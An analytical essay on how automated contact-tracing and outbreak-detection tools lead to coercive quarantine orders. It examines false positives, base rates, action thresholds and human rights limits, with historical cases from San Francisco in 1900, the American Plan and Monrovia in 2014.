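# AI Decision Support in Epidemic Containment and the Ethics of Coercive Quarantine

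## How an outbreak alert becomes a quarantine order, and what a false positive costs

AI decision support in epidemic containment is software that health authorities use to spot outbreaks, find people who may have caught an infection, and rank patients when treatment runs short. Some of this software learns from past data (machine learning) and returns a probability. Much of what governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic was simpler and applied a fixed rule, such as "flag anyone who spent fifteen minutes within two metres of a patient", to phone location records. Either way, an authority may act on the output by confining people, fining those who go out, or giving a ventilator to somebody else. Coercive quarantine is much older than the software, and so are most of the ethical arguments about it. But with the software, an authority can now order tens of thousands of people a week to stay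 at home, on evidence that no official has looked at.

One of those people was an Israeli government office worker whom Israel National News calls "A". She received an official notice to enter quarantine, apparently based on her cell phone data. She checked her diary, found no time when she could have met a patient, and appealed to the Health Ministry more than once. The ministry rejected her appeals. An acquaintance who worked on the tracing programme then asked whether she had chatted on WhatsApp with the person concerned at the date and time in the notice. She had, but the two had never met up. The most likely explanation, which came from the acquaintance and not the ministry, is that the system recorded an electronic contact as a physical one.

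"A" was healthy as far as anyone knew, so hers is a case of quarantine. The health-law scholar Mark Rothstein, in *From SARS to Ebola* (2015), defines quarantine as restricting the movement of people without symptoms who may have been exposed to a communicable disease. Quarantine therefore inevitably includes some people who turn out to be uninfected. Isolation is the separation of people whom doctors know or believe to be infected. Officials and newspapers often use the two words interchangeably, but Rothstein thinks isolation is easier to justify and enforce, because it usually involves fewer people and those with symptoms are generally willing to accept it for the sake of treatment.

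### From a phone record to a police fine

*How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, by Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler and Rachel Aridor Hershkowitz for Brookings, describes how such notices were issued. The Health Ministry gave the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, the name, identity number and phone number of each person with a confirmed diagnosis. The agency had for years kept a counterterrorism database of the location, calls, texts and browsing history of everyone who used an Israeli phone network. It searched this database for people who had been within two metres of the patient for at least fifteen minutes in the previous two weeks, and the ministry sent each of them a text message. The message, reproduced by Oxford Law Faculty (2020), told the recipient that "you were near a coronavirus carrier" and must go into isolation (quarantine, in the terms used here)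 for 14 days. The police received the details and enforced the order with fines and charges.

Errors can enter at every step. The phone number may be wrong or out of date, and Israel's State Comptroller, in *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* (2020), recommended that testing staff check which number each person had used over the previous 14 days. The location may also be too coarse. Michigan Public (2020) reported an estimate by Sharon Perry, a cellular tracing expert, that satellite positioning on civilian phones is accurate to 5 or 6 metres outdoors and 10 to 20 metres indoors. The rule's threshold was two metres, which is too fine for data of this kind to resolve indoors. The system could also flag people who lived above or below a patient in the same building, as Israel Hayom (2020) reported. Privacy International's *Israel* gives the example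 of a food delivery, where location data cannot distinguish two people in one room from two people on either side of the doorway.

Bluetooth signals between phones measure distance more directly, but not very accurately. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* (Hernández-Orallo, Manzoni and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which Bluetooth correctly identified whether a contact was within two metres close to 50% of the time indoors and about 70% outdoors. Adding other phone sensors and machine learning raised that to 83% and 91%. The paper also notes that these figures concern only distance. Whether someone near a patient breathes in enough virus to become infected depends on the air, the patient and the person exposed.

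Neither Brookings nor Oxford Law Faculty describes an official who weighed each match before the text went out, a step that one would hope catches mistakes. In effect, people had already decided every case when they chose the rule and made a match enough to trigger an order. The text left out the uncertainty and stated as fact that the recipient had been near an infected person. The Comptroller asked the ministry to reword it to reflect the location findings more precisely. Police enforce an order the same way whether the recipient's chance of infection is 5% or 80%. Recipients could appeal, but Israel Hayom reported that this could take several days, during which the quarantine remained in force.

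A quarantine order may be called a false positive because the person was never exposed, or because the person was exposed but not infected. In the first case the system had the facts wrong, and a diary or a witness can reveal the mistake. In the second, the person may really have sat beside a patient for an hour, as the system recorded, and only a test or the passage of time will show that they did not catch the virus. The same system can have very different false-positive rates depending on which meaning is used. Israeli officials acknowledged a rate of around 16%, according to Israel Hayom, and their explanation (neighbours on other floors) suggests that they were counting people who were never exposed. The Comptroller counted infections and found that about 3.5% of the people the agency had flagged as contacts eventually tested positive, a share the agency later put at 4.6%. That leaves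 about 95% or more with no confirmed infection, whether or not they had been near a patient, which is compatible with the officials' 16%.

### How good tools produce mostly wrong alerts

A low share of infected people among those flagged need not mean that the tool is bad. It may only mean that the infection is rare. Four quantities settle the matter:

- The base rate is the share of the screened group that is infected before anyone applies the tool.
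- Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of uninfected people whom the tool leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to be infected.

In a city of 1,000,000 people where 0.1% are infected, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 900 of the 1,000 infected people and miss 100. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the 999,000 uninfected people, or 9,990. Of the 10,890 people flagged, 8.3% would be infected (the positive predictive value). For each infected person it found, the tool would flag about eleven uninfected people, some of them exposed and some never exposed. If the authority quarantined everyone flagged at home for 14 days, the uninfected would together spend about 140,000 days in quarantine.

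The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

and the base rate does most of the work in it. The same tool in the same city gives the following results as the infection spreads.

| Base rate | People flagged | Of whom infected | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% |
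| 1% | 18,900 | 9,000 | 47.6% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 90,000 | 90.9% |

At 0.1% prevalence, perfect sensitivity would increase the positive predictive value only to 9.1%, while raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would increase it to 47%.

A second check helps even more if it is independent of the first. Suppose an interviewer who is as accurate as the tool questions all 10,890 people. The interviewer would confirm 810 of the 900 infected and about 100 of the 9,990 uninfected, so 89% of the people still on the list would be infected, but another 90 cases would be missed. An official who reviews a match by looking at the same location record again is not an independent check, because the ceiling or door that caused the software's error will mislead the official too. I suspect this was the problem with the appeals of "A", and that the ministry consulted the same record that had produced the error.

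Contact tracing is meant to avoid this problem by screening people who have been near a patient, a group expected to have a high base rate of infection, but the rate can still be low. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Taiwan quarantined 55,632 contacts, of whom 24 proved to be infected. That is 0.04%, less than half the base rate in the imaginary city. *Comparative Impact of Individual Quarantine vs. Active Monitoring of Contacts* (Peak, Kahn and colleagues, 2020) uses this figure as its low case.

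### The action threshold

Whether 8.3% is enough to confine someone depends on what is at stake on each side. A standard way to set this out is what doctors call the threshold model, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

Let p be the probability that a person is infected. There are four possible outcomes, and each has some value (a "utility"): U1 for confining an infected person, U2 for confining an uninfected one, U3 for leaving an infected person free, and U4 for leaving an uninfected person free. As *The threshold model revisited* sets out for treatment, the expected value of acting is p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2, and the expected value of not acting is p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4. Now write B for U1 − U3, the net benefit of confining an infected person, and C for U4 − U2, the cost of confining an uninfected one. Acting is better than not acting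 when

p·B > (1 − p)·C

and the two sides are equal at the action threshold,

p* = C / (B + C).

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same result in the form 1/(1 + B/C), which shows that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. If confining an infected person does nine times as much good as confining an uninfected person does harm, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. In the city's flagged group, where 8.3% are infected, confinement does more good than harm only if B is more than 11.1 times C, because the list has 11.1 uninfected people for each infected one.

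The same arithmetic can evaluate a whole tool. *Development of Ebola virus disease prediction scores*, a study of screening at the doors of Ebola treatment units, uses a measure called net benefit. This is the share of people whom the tool correctly sends to isolation, minus the share it sends there wrongly multiplied by p*/(1 − p*). In the city example, an authority with a 5% threshold counts each uninfected person confined as one nineteenth of an infected person caught, so using the tool is equivalent to catching 374 infected people without confining anyone uninfected. At a 10% threshold, the weight is one ninth and the net benefit is equivalent to minus 210 infected people caught, so the authority would do better to confine nobody than to confine everyone on the list.

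B and C are hard to determine. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate students with health care experience to list the harms of wrongly isolating someone early in the COVID-19 outbreak and the harms of wrongly failing to isolate someone. The students then divided 100 points among those harms. The threshold is the share of points given to wrongful isolation, which averaged 43%. At that threshold, the tool in the city could not justify any confinement on its own. The exercise was one session with 15 people, and a second method, in which the students judged descriptions of individual patients, produced a considerably lower threshold. The 43% figure therefore does not establish where the threshold should be, a dispute covered in a later section. The exercise does show that people give wrongful confinement real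 weight when they spell out its harms.

### What moves the threshold

Severity is the most obvious influence. The more people a disease kills, the larger B becomes and the lower p* falls. This is why, in an example from Jacobs and colleagues, doctors will treat for malaria on a modest suspicion but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. But quarantine is not necessarily worth much against a frightening disease. Rothstein notes that authorities quarantined several hundred thousand people during SARS, relatively few of whom developed the disease, and that local officials later acknowledged that the response was disproportionate.

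Part of the reason is that B should measure what confinement achieves beyond the next best option. Peak and colleagues compared quarantine with active monitoring, in which health workers check a contact for symptoms, typically twice a day, and isolate the person as soon as any appear. If a disease spreads only once symptoms show, monitoring prevents nearly as much transmission as quarantine. Their model of COVID-19 used two published estimates of the serial interval, the average time between one person developing symptoms and the person they infect developing them. With the longer estimate (7.5 days), quarantining an infected contact instead of monitoring them prevented 0.043 further infections. With the shorter one (4.8 days), which implies considerable spread before symptoms, it prevented 0.93.

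Suppose, for illustration, that two weeks of needless quarantine is one hundredth as bad as one infection. Then the threshold is about 1% on the shorter interval, which was estimated from 24 pairs of patients, and about 19% on the longer one, which was estimated from 6. So when an authority most wants a threshold, its estimate may be uncertain by a factor of eighteen. On the longer interval, an authority would have to quarantine 468 contacts to avert one infection if 5% of them were infected, and almost 54,000 if the proportion were that of Taiwan's SARS contacts.

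An authority has the strongest reason to quarantine people early in an epidemic, when it has the worst information about whom to quarantine. Stopping one case early may prevent a long chain of others. *Decentralised, privacy-preserving Bayesian inference for mobile phone contact tracing* (2020) proposes an app that would compute each user's probability of infection and advise staying at home whenever that was expected to lose fewer days of life. Under the paper's formula, when each case infects R others on average and R is below 1, a single infection leads to −1/ln(R) in total, which is about 2.8 when R is 0.7 and 9.5 when R is 0.9. So B is large when an outbreak is close to escaping control. Once the virus is widespread, keeping someone from infecting a neighbour often only postpones the neighbour's infection, and B shrinks. Rothstein quotes the specialists Martin Cetron and Julius Landwirth,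 who advised that for influenza, quarantine of individual contacts may work while transmission is limited and may be ineffective once it is sustained. But the base rate rises as the epidemic spreads, and the positive predictive value rises with it.

Quarantine does not need to catch everyone, however. Rothstein defends what public health lawyers call a "leaky quarantine", since an epidemic shrinks as soon as new infections fall below the number of people who recover or die. But in the model of Peak and colleagues, the authority had to trace and quarantine at least three quarters of contacts to bring COVID-19 under control without other measures. Under those conditions, a strict threshold that spares uninfected people but misses half the infected would fail to control the outbreak, and confining the people it did flag would do the public little good.

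The harshness of the measure enters the calculation through C. The next table shows invented weights for each measure, with a benefit if the person is infected and a cost if the person is not, both on the same scale.

| Measure | Benefit if infected (B) | Cost if uninfected (C) | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the next milder measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to stay at home | 30 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
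| Home order with fines | 75 | 10 | 12% | 17% |
| Guarded facility | 90 | 50 | 36% | 73% |

With these weights, the people on the city's list, at 8.3%, should receive only advice. A guarded facility should be compared with a home order, which would already provide most of the benefit. The facility adds 15 points of protection but also 40 points of harm. It looks defensible at 36% only when the alternative is to do nothing, and officials who compare harsh measures with inaction will find them easier to justify than they are.

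Denial of care is the most severe measure on the scale, because a patient wrongly denied it may die, and no appeal can reverse that. When a hospital withholds a ventilator, the relevant probability becomes the chance that the patient would die even with one, so a false positive is a patient who would have lived. The formula still applies, with C now representing a death.

### Necessity, proportionality and the least restrictive alternative

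Human rights law sets out a similar structure in words. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty in this field, lets states limit some rights to protect public health. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which experts drafted in 1984, interpret what the treaty permits. A limitation is "necessary" only if it answers a pressing public or social need, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim, and the state must judge this on objective considerations. The state bears the burden of justifying the limitation and may use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires. Anyone subject to an abusive limitation must be able to challenge it. The UN human rights office's *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (April 2020) restated the core of this for the pandemic, that a restriction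 must be the least intrusive of the options that might achieve the result, which is the condition in the last column of the table.

The Principles are guidance, not a treaty. In response to abuses during the pandemic, experts drafted a successor, the Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies. An essay from the Petrie-Flom Center (2023) argues that it too will need a firm place in international law to have much effect. One Siracusa provision is also hard to apply to quarantine. It forbids a state that suspends rights in an emergency from imposing measures "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". An epidemic may be an actual danger to the public, but the danger from any one quarantined person is nearly always potential, and the text does not specify which danger counts.

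The European Court of Human Rights enforced the test in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005; full text on BAILII). In 1994 a Swedish man learned that he had HIV and had infected a younger man. A county medical officer instructed him to tell partners, use condoms, limit his drinking and keep his appointments. He missed five appointments, and in February 1995 a court ordered his compulsory isolation in a hospital. Courts kept renewing the order until December 2001. Because he repeatedly ran away, he spent only about a year and a half of that time in confinement.

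The European Court asked whether the disease was dangerous to public health, which nobody disputed, and whether detention was "the last resort" because the authorities had considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. The Swedish government could not name any less severe measure it had considered for him while the order was in force. There was also no sign that he had infected anyone in his years at large. The Court unanimously found that Sweden had violated his right to liberty and awarded him €12,000 in damages.

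The man in this case had HIV (p = 1), so there was no false positive about infection. Nobody knew whether he would pass it on, and a psychiatrist had told the Swedish courts that he and everyone else could only guess. Sweden still lost, because it had not compared confinement with milder measures. The Court's criteria refer to "the person infected", so they do not strictly cover someone like "A", whom an authority confines on a probability of infection. But it would be strange if a state owed less justification to a person who is probably healthy than to one who is certainly ill.

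## Quarantine before algorithms: San Francisco 1900, the American Plan and Monrovia 2014

Authorities confined people on thin evidence long before they had phone records to search. They usually found a sign of disease in a place or a class of people and confined everyone in it. When they confine a place, public health writers call the measure a *cordon sanitaire*, a line that people may not freely cross in either direction. Rothstein notes that American authorities have rarely used one, and gives San Francisco's Chinatown in 1900 as the notable exception. Chinese residents challenged two of the city's restrictions in court that spring, and a federal judge struck down both.

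### Chinatown, March to June 1900

On 6 March 1900 a Chinese resident named Wong Chut King died in the basement of the Globe Hotel in Chinatown. He had swollen lymph nodes, the typical sign of bubonic plague. According to the Science History Institute's *San Francisco's Plague Years*, city officials immediately quarantined the quarter, confining 20,000 people before Joseph Kinyoun, the federal quarantine officer for the port, had identified the bacterium. National Geographic recounts that the city soon lifted the cordon under pressure from businessmen who feared for its trade. Shortly afterward, on 11 March, a rat and two guinea pigs that Kinyoun had inoculated with the dead man's tissue died, which confirmed plague.

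For the next two months the board of health searched house to house for the sick, but residents shut their doors and hid their sick and their dead. They knew what had happened in Honolulu in January, when officials burning infected houses lost control of the fire and, according to PBS's *Plague at the Golden Gate*, white residents with clubs and revolvers threatened to kill Asians who strayed from the evacuation route. *Plague in Honolulu* (1900), a note in the medical journal *The Hospital*, reported that the burnings had left 8,000 people homeless and that 7,400 Japanese and Chinese people were still in quarantine.

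By mid-May Kinyoun had four proven cases and could find no connection between them, which he took to mean that plague was already spreading unseen. He expected people to flee as soon as a thorough search began and to carry the disease across California. The board had almost no money. At one point it had ten inspectors for the whole quarter, and they had not found one sick person. Controlling the exits looked to these officials like the only thing they could do.

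Officials first restricted travel. Walter Wyman, the surgeon general in Washington, obtained regulations that let him bar "Asiatics" from trains and ships unless they held a certificate from Kinyoun. In practice, Chinese residents who wanted to leave the city had to accept an injection of Haffkine's prophylactic, an early plague vaccine. Kinyoun maintained that the injections were voluntary because travellers could try to satisfy the regulations another way. Wong Wai, a merchant, sued on behalf of the city's 25,000 Chinese residents.

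William Morrow, a federal circuit judge, heard the case and granted an injunction on 28 May. In *Wong Wai v. Williamson*, Morrow (1900) first found that the city's elected supervisors had never passed any rule for the health board to enforce. He then noted that the board had restricted Chinese residents without declaring any house or block infected. They could move freely within the city but could not leave it, while the rest of its 350,000 inhabitants could. The only reason the board's lawyer gave was that Asians were more liable to plague than other people, and he produced no evidence for this.

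Morrow thought the medical objection even more serious. Wyman had warned in his own instructions against giving the Haffkine injection to anyone already exposed, because it could kill someone incubating the disease. It was meant for people about to enter an infected place, but the board required it of people about to leave one. The rule therefore endangered travellers who had been exposed, and the city had no reason to hold those who had not.

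The supervisors fixed the first defect within a day by authorising the board to quarantine "persons, houses, places, and districts". On 29 May the board ordered a quarantine of Chinatown until further notice. It cited nine deaths over three months that four doctors, including Kinyoun, had investigated and attributed to plague. Police surrounded the district and, according to PBS, began building an eight-foot wall of cement blocks and barbed wire.

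The cordon officially covered everyone inside the boundary streets, but the line ran behind certain houses and left them out. In the 900 block of Stockton Street, it excluded two premises belonging to people of another race and included their Chinese neighbours. One of those neighbours, Jew Ho, ran a grocery at number 926 and had lost the many customers who lived outside the line. He sued on behalf of himself and more than 10,000 other residents.

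Jew Ho swore in his suit that he had never had plague or been near it. The board replied that it had no knowledge or belief about whether he had had it, but disputed that he had never been exposed, on the ground that he was a Chinese person who lived in the district. Morrow (1900), in *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, treated the board's ignorance as a weakness in its case on the merits, not a mere fault of drafting. He reasoned that a board that confines 10,000 people can know nothing about most of them.

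Morrow ruled against the cordon on 15 June, on two grounds. The first was that it could not contain the disease. Health officers ordinarily quarantine the infected house to keep the disease among as few people as possible. The San Francisco board had shut more than 10,000 people in together and let them trade and visit freely, although it claimed deaths in only seven or eight of the twelve blocks. Morrow wrote that if plague was present, this would help it spread. The second ground was that the cordon excluded white premises. The board explained that Chinese residents might pass the disease to one another, but Morrow found this insufficient. He held that the cordon violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, applying the Supreme Court's phrase from an earlier case about San Francisco's Chinese laundries, that officials had enforced a neutral rule "with an evil eye and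 an unequal hand".

Several doctors also swore that there was no plague in the city. None of them had seen a living case, and no one appeared to have caught the disease from any of the dead. Morrow said he found them convincing but declined to rule on the point, because a health board must be free to act even on a suspicion. His order let the board quarantine any particular place it had reason to believe was infected. It also let a doctor chosen by the Chinese residents' association attend autopsies, so that the people the board confined could check its evidence. Under the legal test described earlier, Morrow deferred to the experts on the alert and judged the response himself.

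Around the same time, another federal judge, John De Haven, freed a man who had been in the quarter for one hour when the cordon caught him. The quarantine officer said the man had probably been exposed, but the officer could not substantiate this.

### A correct alert and thousands of needless confinements

The doctors' view and Morrow's private opinion were both wrong. In early 1901 a federal commission of three scientists presented what Link's *Development of Plague Control in the Western States* calls unquestionable evidence of plague. Link counts 121 cases and 113 deaths by the time the outbreak ended in 1904. White physicians had attributed one patient's death to typhoid, but Kinyoun examined the body and found a large plague swelling and the plague organism.

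The board's alert was correct, yet nearly everyone the board confined was harmless. Both can be true because the alert and the confinement order rest on different claims. An alert about an area is true if at least one person there is infected, so it is more likely to be true the more people the area contains. Suppose each resident independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being infected. A household of five then has a 0.05% chance of containing a case, a block of 830 people has about an 8% chance, and a district of 10,000 has a 63% chance. The chance that any given resident is infected remains 0.01% throughout. A health board that draws a wider line is therefore more likely to be right about the area, but it also confines more healthy people.

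Nine deaths among 10,000 people is 0.09%, but the board had certainly missed cases, so the actual base rate in Chinatown was higher, though still low. *Annotations* (1902), an editorial note in *The Hospital*, pointed out that over seven months of 1902 San Francisco had reported more than 30 plague cases and the same number of deaths. Plague does not kill everyone it infects, so families were probably hiding the sick and reporting only the hopeless cases.

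The death count still gives a rough upper limit on the share of confined residents who were infected. *Preserving Liberty and Protecting Public Health* (Karlen, 2007) cites a World Health Organization estimate that untreated plague kills 30% to 60% of patients, so 113 deaths would imply about 190 to 380 cases. Even if all these cases, which occurred over four years, had been inside the cordon at once, they would have made up at most 3.8% of its 10,000 residents. At least 96% of the people confined would still have been false positives, either never exposed or exposed but not infected. Deaths that families concealed would raise the limit, but only a great many of them would make the typical resident a danger to others.

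The way plague spreads made the cordon even less effective. Rothstein explains that people catch the bubonic form from the bites of fleas that live on rodents, and that only the rarer pneumonic form passes between people through the air. Police could not keep rats from crossing the line, and although Wyman had recommended killing them as early as 16 May 1900, the city did not start trapping them systematically until November 1902, when 15 of the first 481 were found to carry plague. Exempting white-owned houses made no sense either, since a rat in Jew Ho's grocery could move next door. The cordon also endangered Chinese residents by keeping people who had never been exposed in the place where exposure was most likely.

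The Chinatown cordon also gave residents no way to complete their quarantine. Bubonic plague incubates for two to ten days, so a person kept away from any source of infection could safely leave after ten. The cordon lasted 17 days with no set end date, and each new suspicious death was a reason to keep everyone confined.

Plague control nearly ended with the cordon. Morrow's order still allowed the board to quarantine houses, but the governor had refused to help, Kinyoun faced a contempt charge for allegedly disobeying the first injunction, and Washington withdrew its inspectors on 18 June. Link records that active measures stopped while laboratories went on confirming cases. Work started again only after the commission's 1901 report, when crews disinfected 1,180 houses. When plague returned in 1907, the city asked for federal help straight away and concentrated on killing rats.

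### The American Plan, from 1918

Jew Ho's victory did not make American courts generally strict in reviewing quarantines. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), which concerned a man who refused a smallpox vaccination, the Supreme Court held that judges should leave public health measures alone unless they were arbitrary or went beyond what safety required. In *Quarantine*, Pennell (2008) finds the rulings that followed inconsistent. The outcome seemed to depend on who the plaintiff was (drunks, immigrants and suspected prostitutes usually lost), how much proof of exposure or illness the officials had, and whether the officials had discriminated openly.

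The American Plan was a programme that detained women to control venereal disease. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, its allies reported that venereal disease had in some cases put a third of their men out of action, according to California Lutheran University's *Women*. Penicillin was not yet available, and army planners regarded the disease as a direct threat to the war effort. Officials began by suppressing prostitution around the training camps. When they learned that most infected servicemen had caught their infections at home, they extended the policy to the whole country. They widened it again after learning that most of the women thought to have infected the men were not professional prostitutes. Each expansion followed evidence about where infections came from, but it probably also lowered the base rate of infection among the women targeted, because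 it brought in women with less and less connection to any known case.

Congress gave the programme its federal basis in the Chamberlain–Kahn Act of July 1918, and federal officials pressed every state to adopt a "model law". This law let health officers forcibly examine anyone they "reasonably suspected" of having a venereal disease and isolate those who tested positive until they were no longer infectious. It applied to both sexes on paper, but officers used it almost entirely against women.

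The scheme depended on what counted as reasonable suspicion. An Ohio regulation required health commissioners to treat all known prostitutes, "and persons associating with them", as reasonably suspected. Officials did not have to assess a woman individually if she fell into the category. Israel's rule of two metres and fifteen minutes worked the same way, though association with a prostitute is far vaguer than distance from a patient. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1922.

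Stern (2019), in *America's Forgotten Mass Imprisonment of Women Believed to Be Sexually Immoral*, reports that officers elsewhere could detain a woman on even weaker grounds, such as sitting alone in a restaurant or changing jobs. In Sacramento, officers rounded up nearly two dozen women on a single day in 1919, including Margaret Hennessey, who was out walking. The New Republic's review of Stern's book adds that women of colour and working-class women made up a disproportionate share of those arrested.

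The programme detained tens of thousands of people in all, according to WHYY's *The American Plan*. Officials held them in reformatories, workhouses and jails as well as in special hospitals, treated them with arsenic and mercury, and sometimes sterilised them. WHYY describes the drugs as toxic and ineffective. A woman whom the law held until she was no longer infectious had no foreseeable release date if her treatment did not work.

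It is much harder to say how many of the women were uninfected, and even complete records would not settle the matter because the examinations were crude. But The New Republic reports that officials kept some women locked up after they had tested negative, because they considered the women's supposed promiscuity a threat to soldiers' morals. Judged by the authorities' own test, these women were false positives of the detention programme. A more accurate test would not have helped them, since officials were not confining people only for infection. Anyone who judges a containment programme by the accuracy of its tool first needs to know whether a negative result leads to release.

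Some judges did ask for proof. In 1919 the Iowa Supreme Court released a man suspected of gonorrhoea because the statute covered infected people and did not mention suspected cases. In 1921 a California court decided that a woman's agreement to have sex for money was not enough reason to believe that she had a venereal disease. Others did not ask for proof. In 1944 the Illinois Supreme Court called suspected prostitutes "natural subjects and carriers of venereal disease".

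No single ruling ended the American Plan the way Morrow's had ended the cordon. Pennell describes a slow change in which venereal disease became treatable by mid-century, fear of it faded, and courts began to examine officials' evidence more closely. But in 1973 a federal appeals court still accepted the Plan's underlying inference that it was reasonable to suspect known prostitutes of being a prime source of infection.

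### West Point, August 2014

Large-scale quarantine became rare after the first half of the twentieth century. It returned with SARS in 2003 and with the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when the disease was killing about 70% of those infected and doctors had no vaccine and no widely available treatment. Governments in the region closed schools, banned gatherings and brought back cordons around whole areas. The threshold for such measures is low when a disease is that deadly.

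West Point is a crowded township on the shore of Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. On 16 August 2014 residents raided a holding centre there for suspected Ebola patients. Patients fled, and the crowd carried off possibly contaminated bedding. President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf announced a quarantine of the whole township for 21 days, the longest that Ebola normally takes to cause symptoms. She blamed people for denying the disease and ignoring health workers' advice. In her government's view, infected people had just disappeared into a dense neighbourhood hostile to the staff who would have to find them.

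Soldiers and police sealed West Point with barbed wire on 20 August, confining tens of thousands of people because of where they lived. Many woke to find the roads closed. Crowds tried to break out the same day, security forces opened fire, and a 15-year-old boy, Shakie Kamara, died after he was shot in the legs. Food became scarce and expensive inside the cordon, which the government lifted on 30 August.

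In both San Francisco and Monrovia, the authorities imposed a cordon after their search for the sick had broken down. Residents had obstructed the search because they feared what officials would do to the people they found. Officials can impose a cordon without residents' cooperation, which makes it attractive, but they still need a great deal of cooperation to find cases inside it.

Lifting the West Point cordon early also limited what it could achieve. Someone infected on the day before it began could have walked out on 30 August with more than a week of possible incubation left. Ebola patients generally do not infect others until they have symptoms, so daily monitoring of contacts could have done nearly as much as confining them. A Maine judge relied on the same fact that October when he declined to quarantine the nurse Kaci Hickox. Daily checks in West Point would have needed health workers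 whom residents trusted enough to let in. Liberia was short of both workers and trust, though sending soldiers was unlikely to increase either.

Rothstein uses the Liberian quarantine as his case study of the dire consequences of ignoring four ethical requirements: that a quarantine be necessary and scientifically grounded, that it infringe liberty as little as possible, that the authority look after the people it confines, and that it justify itself to them in public. Johnson Sirleaf admitted in 2015 that using troops had been a mistake and made tensions worse.

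## Automated outbreak detection and the 2026 Ebola response

Officials in San Francisco and Monrovia learned of their outbreaks from cases and deaths. Health agencies now also search for outbreaks in the news, mainly through Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a system led by the World Health Organization (WHO). EIOS software collects reports of illness from around the world, and analysts pick out the few that may point to a new outbreak. The system flags events and places, so a false alarm leads to confinement only if a government acts on it.

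### From a news report to a confirmed outbreak

The software first collects items from news, social media and, in some countries, local radio, according to Etien Luc Koua, who manages emergency intelligence for WHO's African office (ICT&health, *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks*, 2026).

The software next identifies each item's language, translates it where necessary, and tags it with the diseases, symptoms and places it mentions. Much of this has traditionally relied on fixed rules that match the text against word lists in many languages. The software then filters the items, removing repeats and grouping articles about the same event, so that an analyst can look only at, say, reports of bleeding and fever in Central Africa.

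In the fourth step, a human analyst reads the remaining articles and discards those about past epidemics, vaccination campaigns and "football fever". If something still looks worrying, WHO asks the government concerned to verify it. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks, the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. Finally, a team visits the area, examines patients and sends samples to a laboratory. WHO's *Alert and response* adds that the organisation makes an initial risk assessment of every event it verifies.

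WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) publishes counts for several of these stages. A "raw signal" is any item the system scans. Analysts categorise the signals that meet a threshold for detailed assessment, and escalate those that require action. The next table combines the figures for 10 to 16 August with WHO's figures for a week in early summer and the week after it.

| Week in 2026 | Raw signals screened | Categorised | Escalated | New events verified | Raw signals per verified event |
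|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June–5 July | 672,000 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 336,000 |
| 10–16 August | 627,661 | 20 | 14 | 2 | 314,000 |
| 17–23 August | 604,275 | 31 | 21 | 2 | 302,000 |
| All three | 1,903,936 | 65 | 43 | 6 | 317,000 |

About three raw signals in a million became verified new events. Most of the rest were ordinary news items that nobody took for a warning, so they shouldn't be counted as false alarms. Dividing the six verified events by the 65 signals that analysts categorised gives a fairer rate of 9%. This is still rough, because an event verified in one week may have started as a signal in an earlier one, and some of the other 59 signals may have concerned real outbreaks that WHO already knew about.

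The answer also depends heavily on what counts as an event. South Korea's disease agency used EIOS to screen nearly 100,000 articles between June and October 2023 and found 425 events, or about one for every 235 articles, according to an EIOS newsletter. But the most frequent were dengue and mpox, which were already known to be spreading, whereas WHO's last column counts only new events.

The table cannot show false negatives, because nobody checks which of the 600,000 items rejected each week described a real outbreak, and an outbreak that no journalist or social media user mentions never enters the system. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026) that a detection system need not represent the whole population and should oversample the places where trouble is most likely. News scanning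 tends to do the reverse, because it collects the most reports from places with the most reporters.

### Search terms, language models and how to score them

Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, estimated flu from Google searches instead of reports. Its engineers compared 50 million common searches with five years of official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. Its estimates were about a day old, while the official figures were one to two weeks old. But the system missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in early 2013 it estimated about twice as many visits as the authorities had counted. The political scientist David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. People also search for flu when the news frightens them, and Google kept changing the search engine, both of which could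 distort the estimates. Google stopped publishing them in 2015. Successors such as ARGO combine searches with official counts and refit the model every week to keep errors from building up. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* (Mendes, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) treats ARGO as a standard benchmark for newer flu models.

Outbreak detection systems began using language models to read reports. A language model can usually tell a report of three deaths from a report about a film in which three people die, which is difficult with a word list. It can also translate the report, extract the number of cases and the name of the village, and draft a summary. The Biothreats Emergence, Analysis, and Communications Network (BEACON), an open-access service at Boston University, uses language models this way and has experts check the output. WHO introduced the second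 version of EIOS in Berlin on 13 October 2025 (WHO, 2025). The EIOS newsletter also describes an AI tool that helps analysts in Africa spot threats among the many articles.

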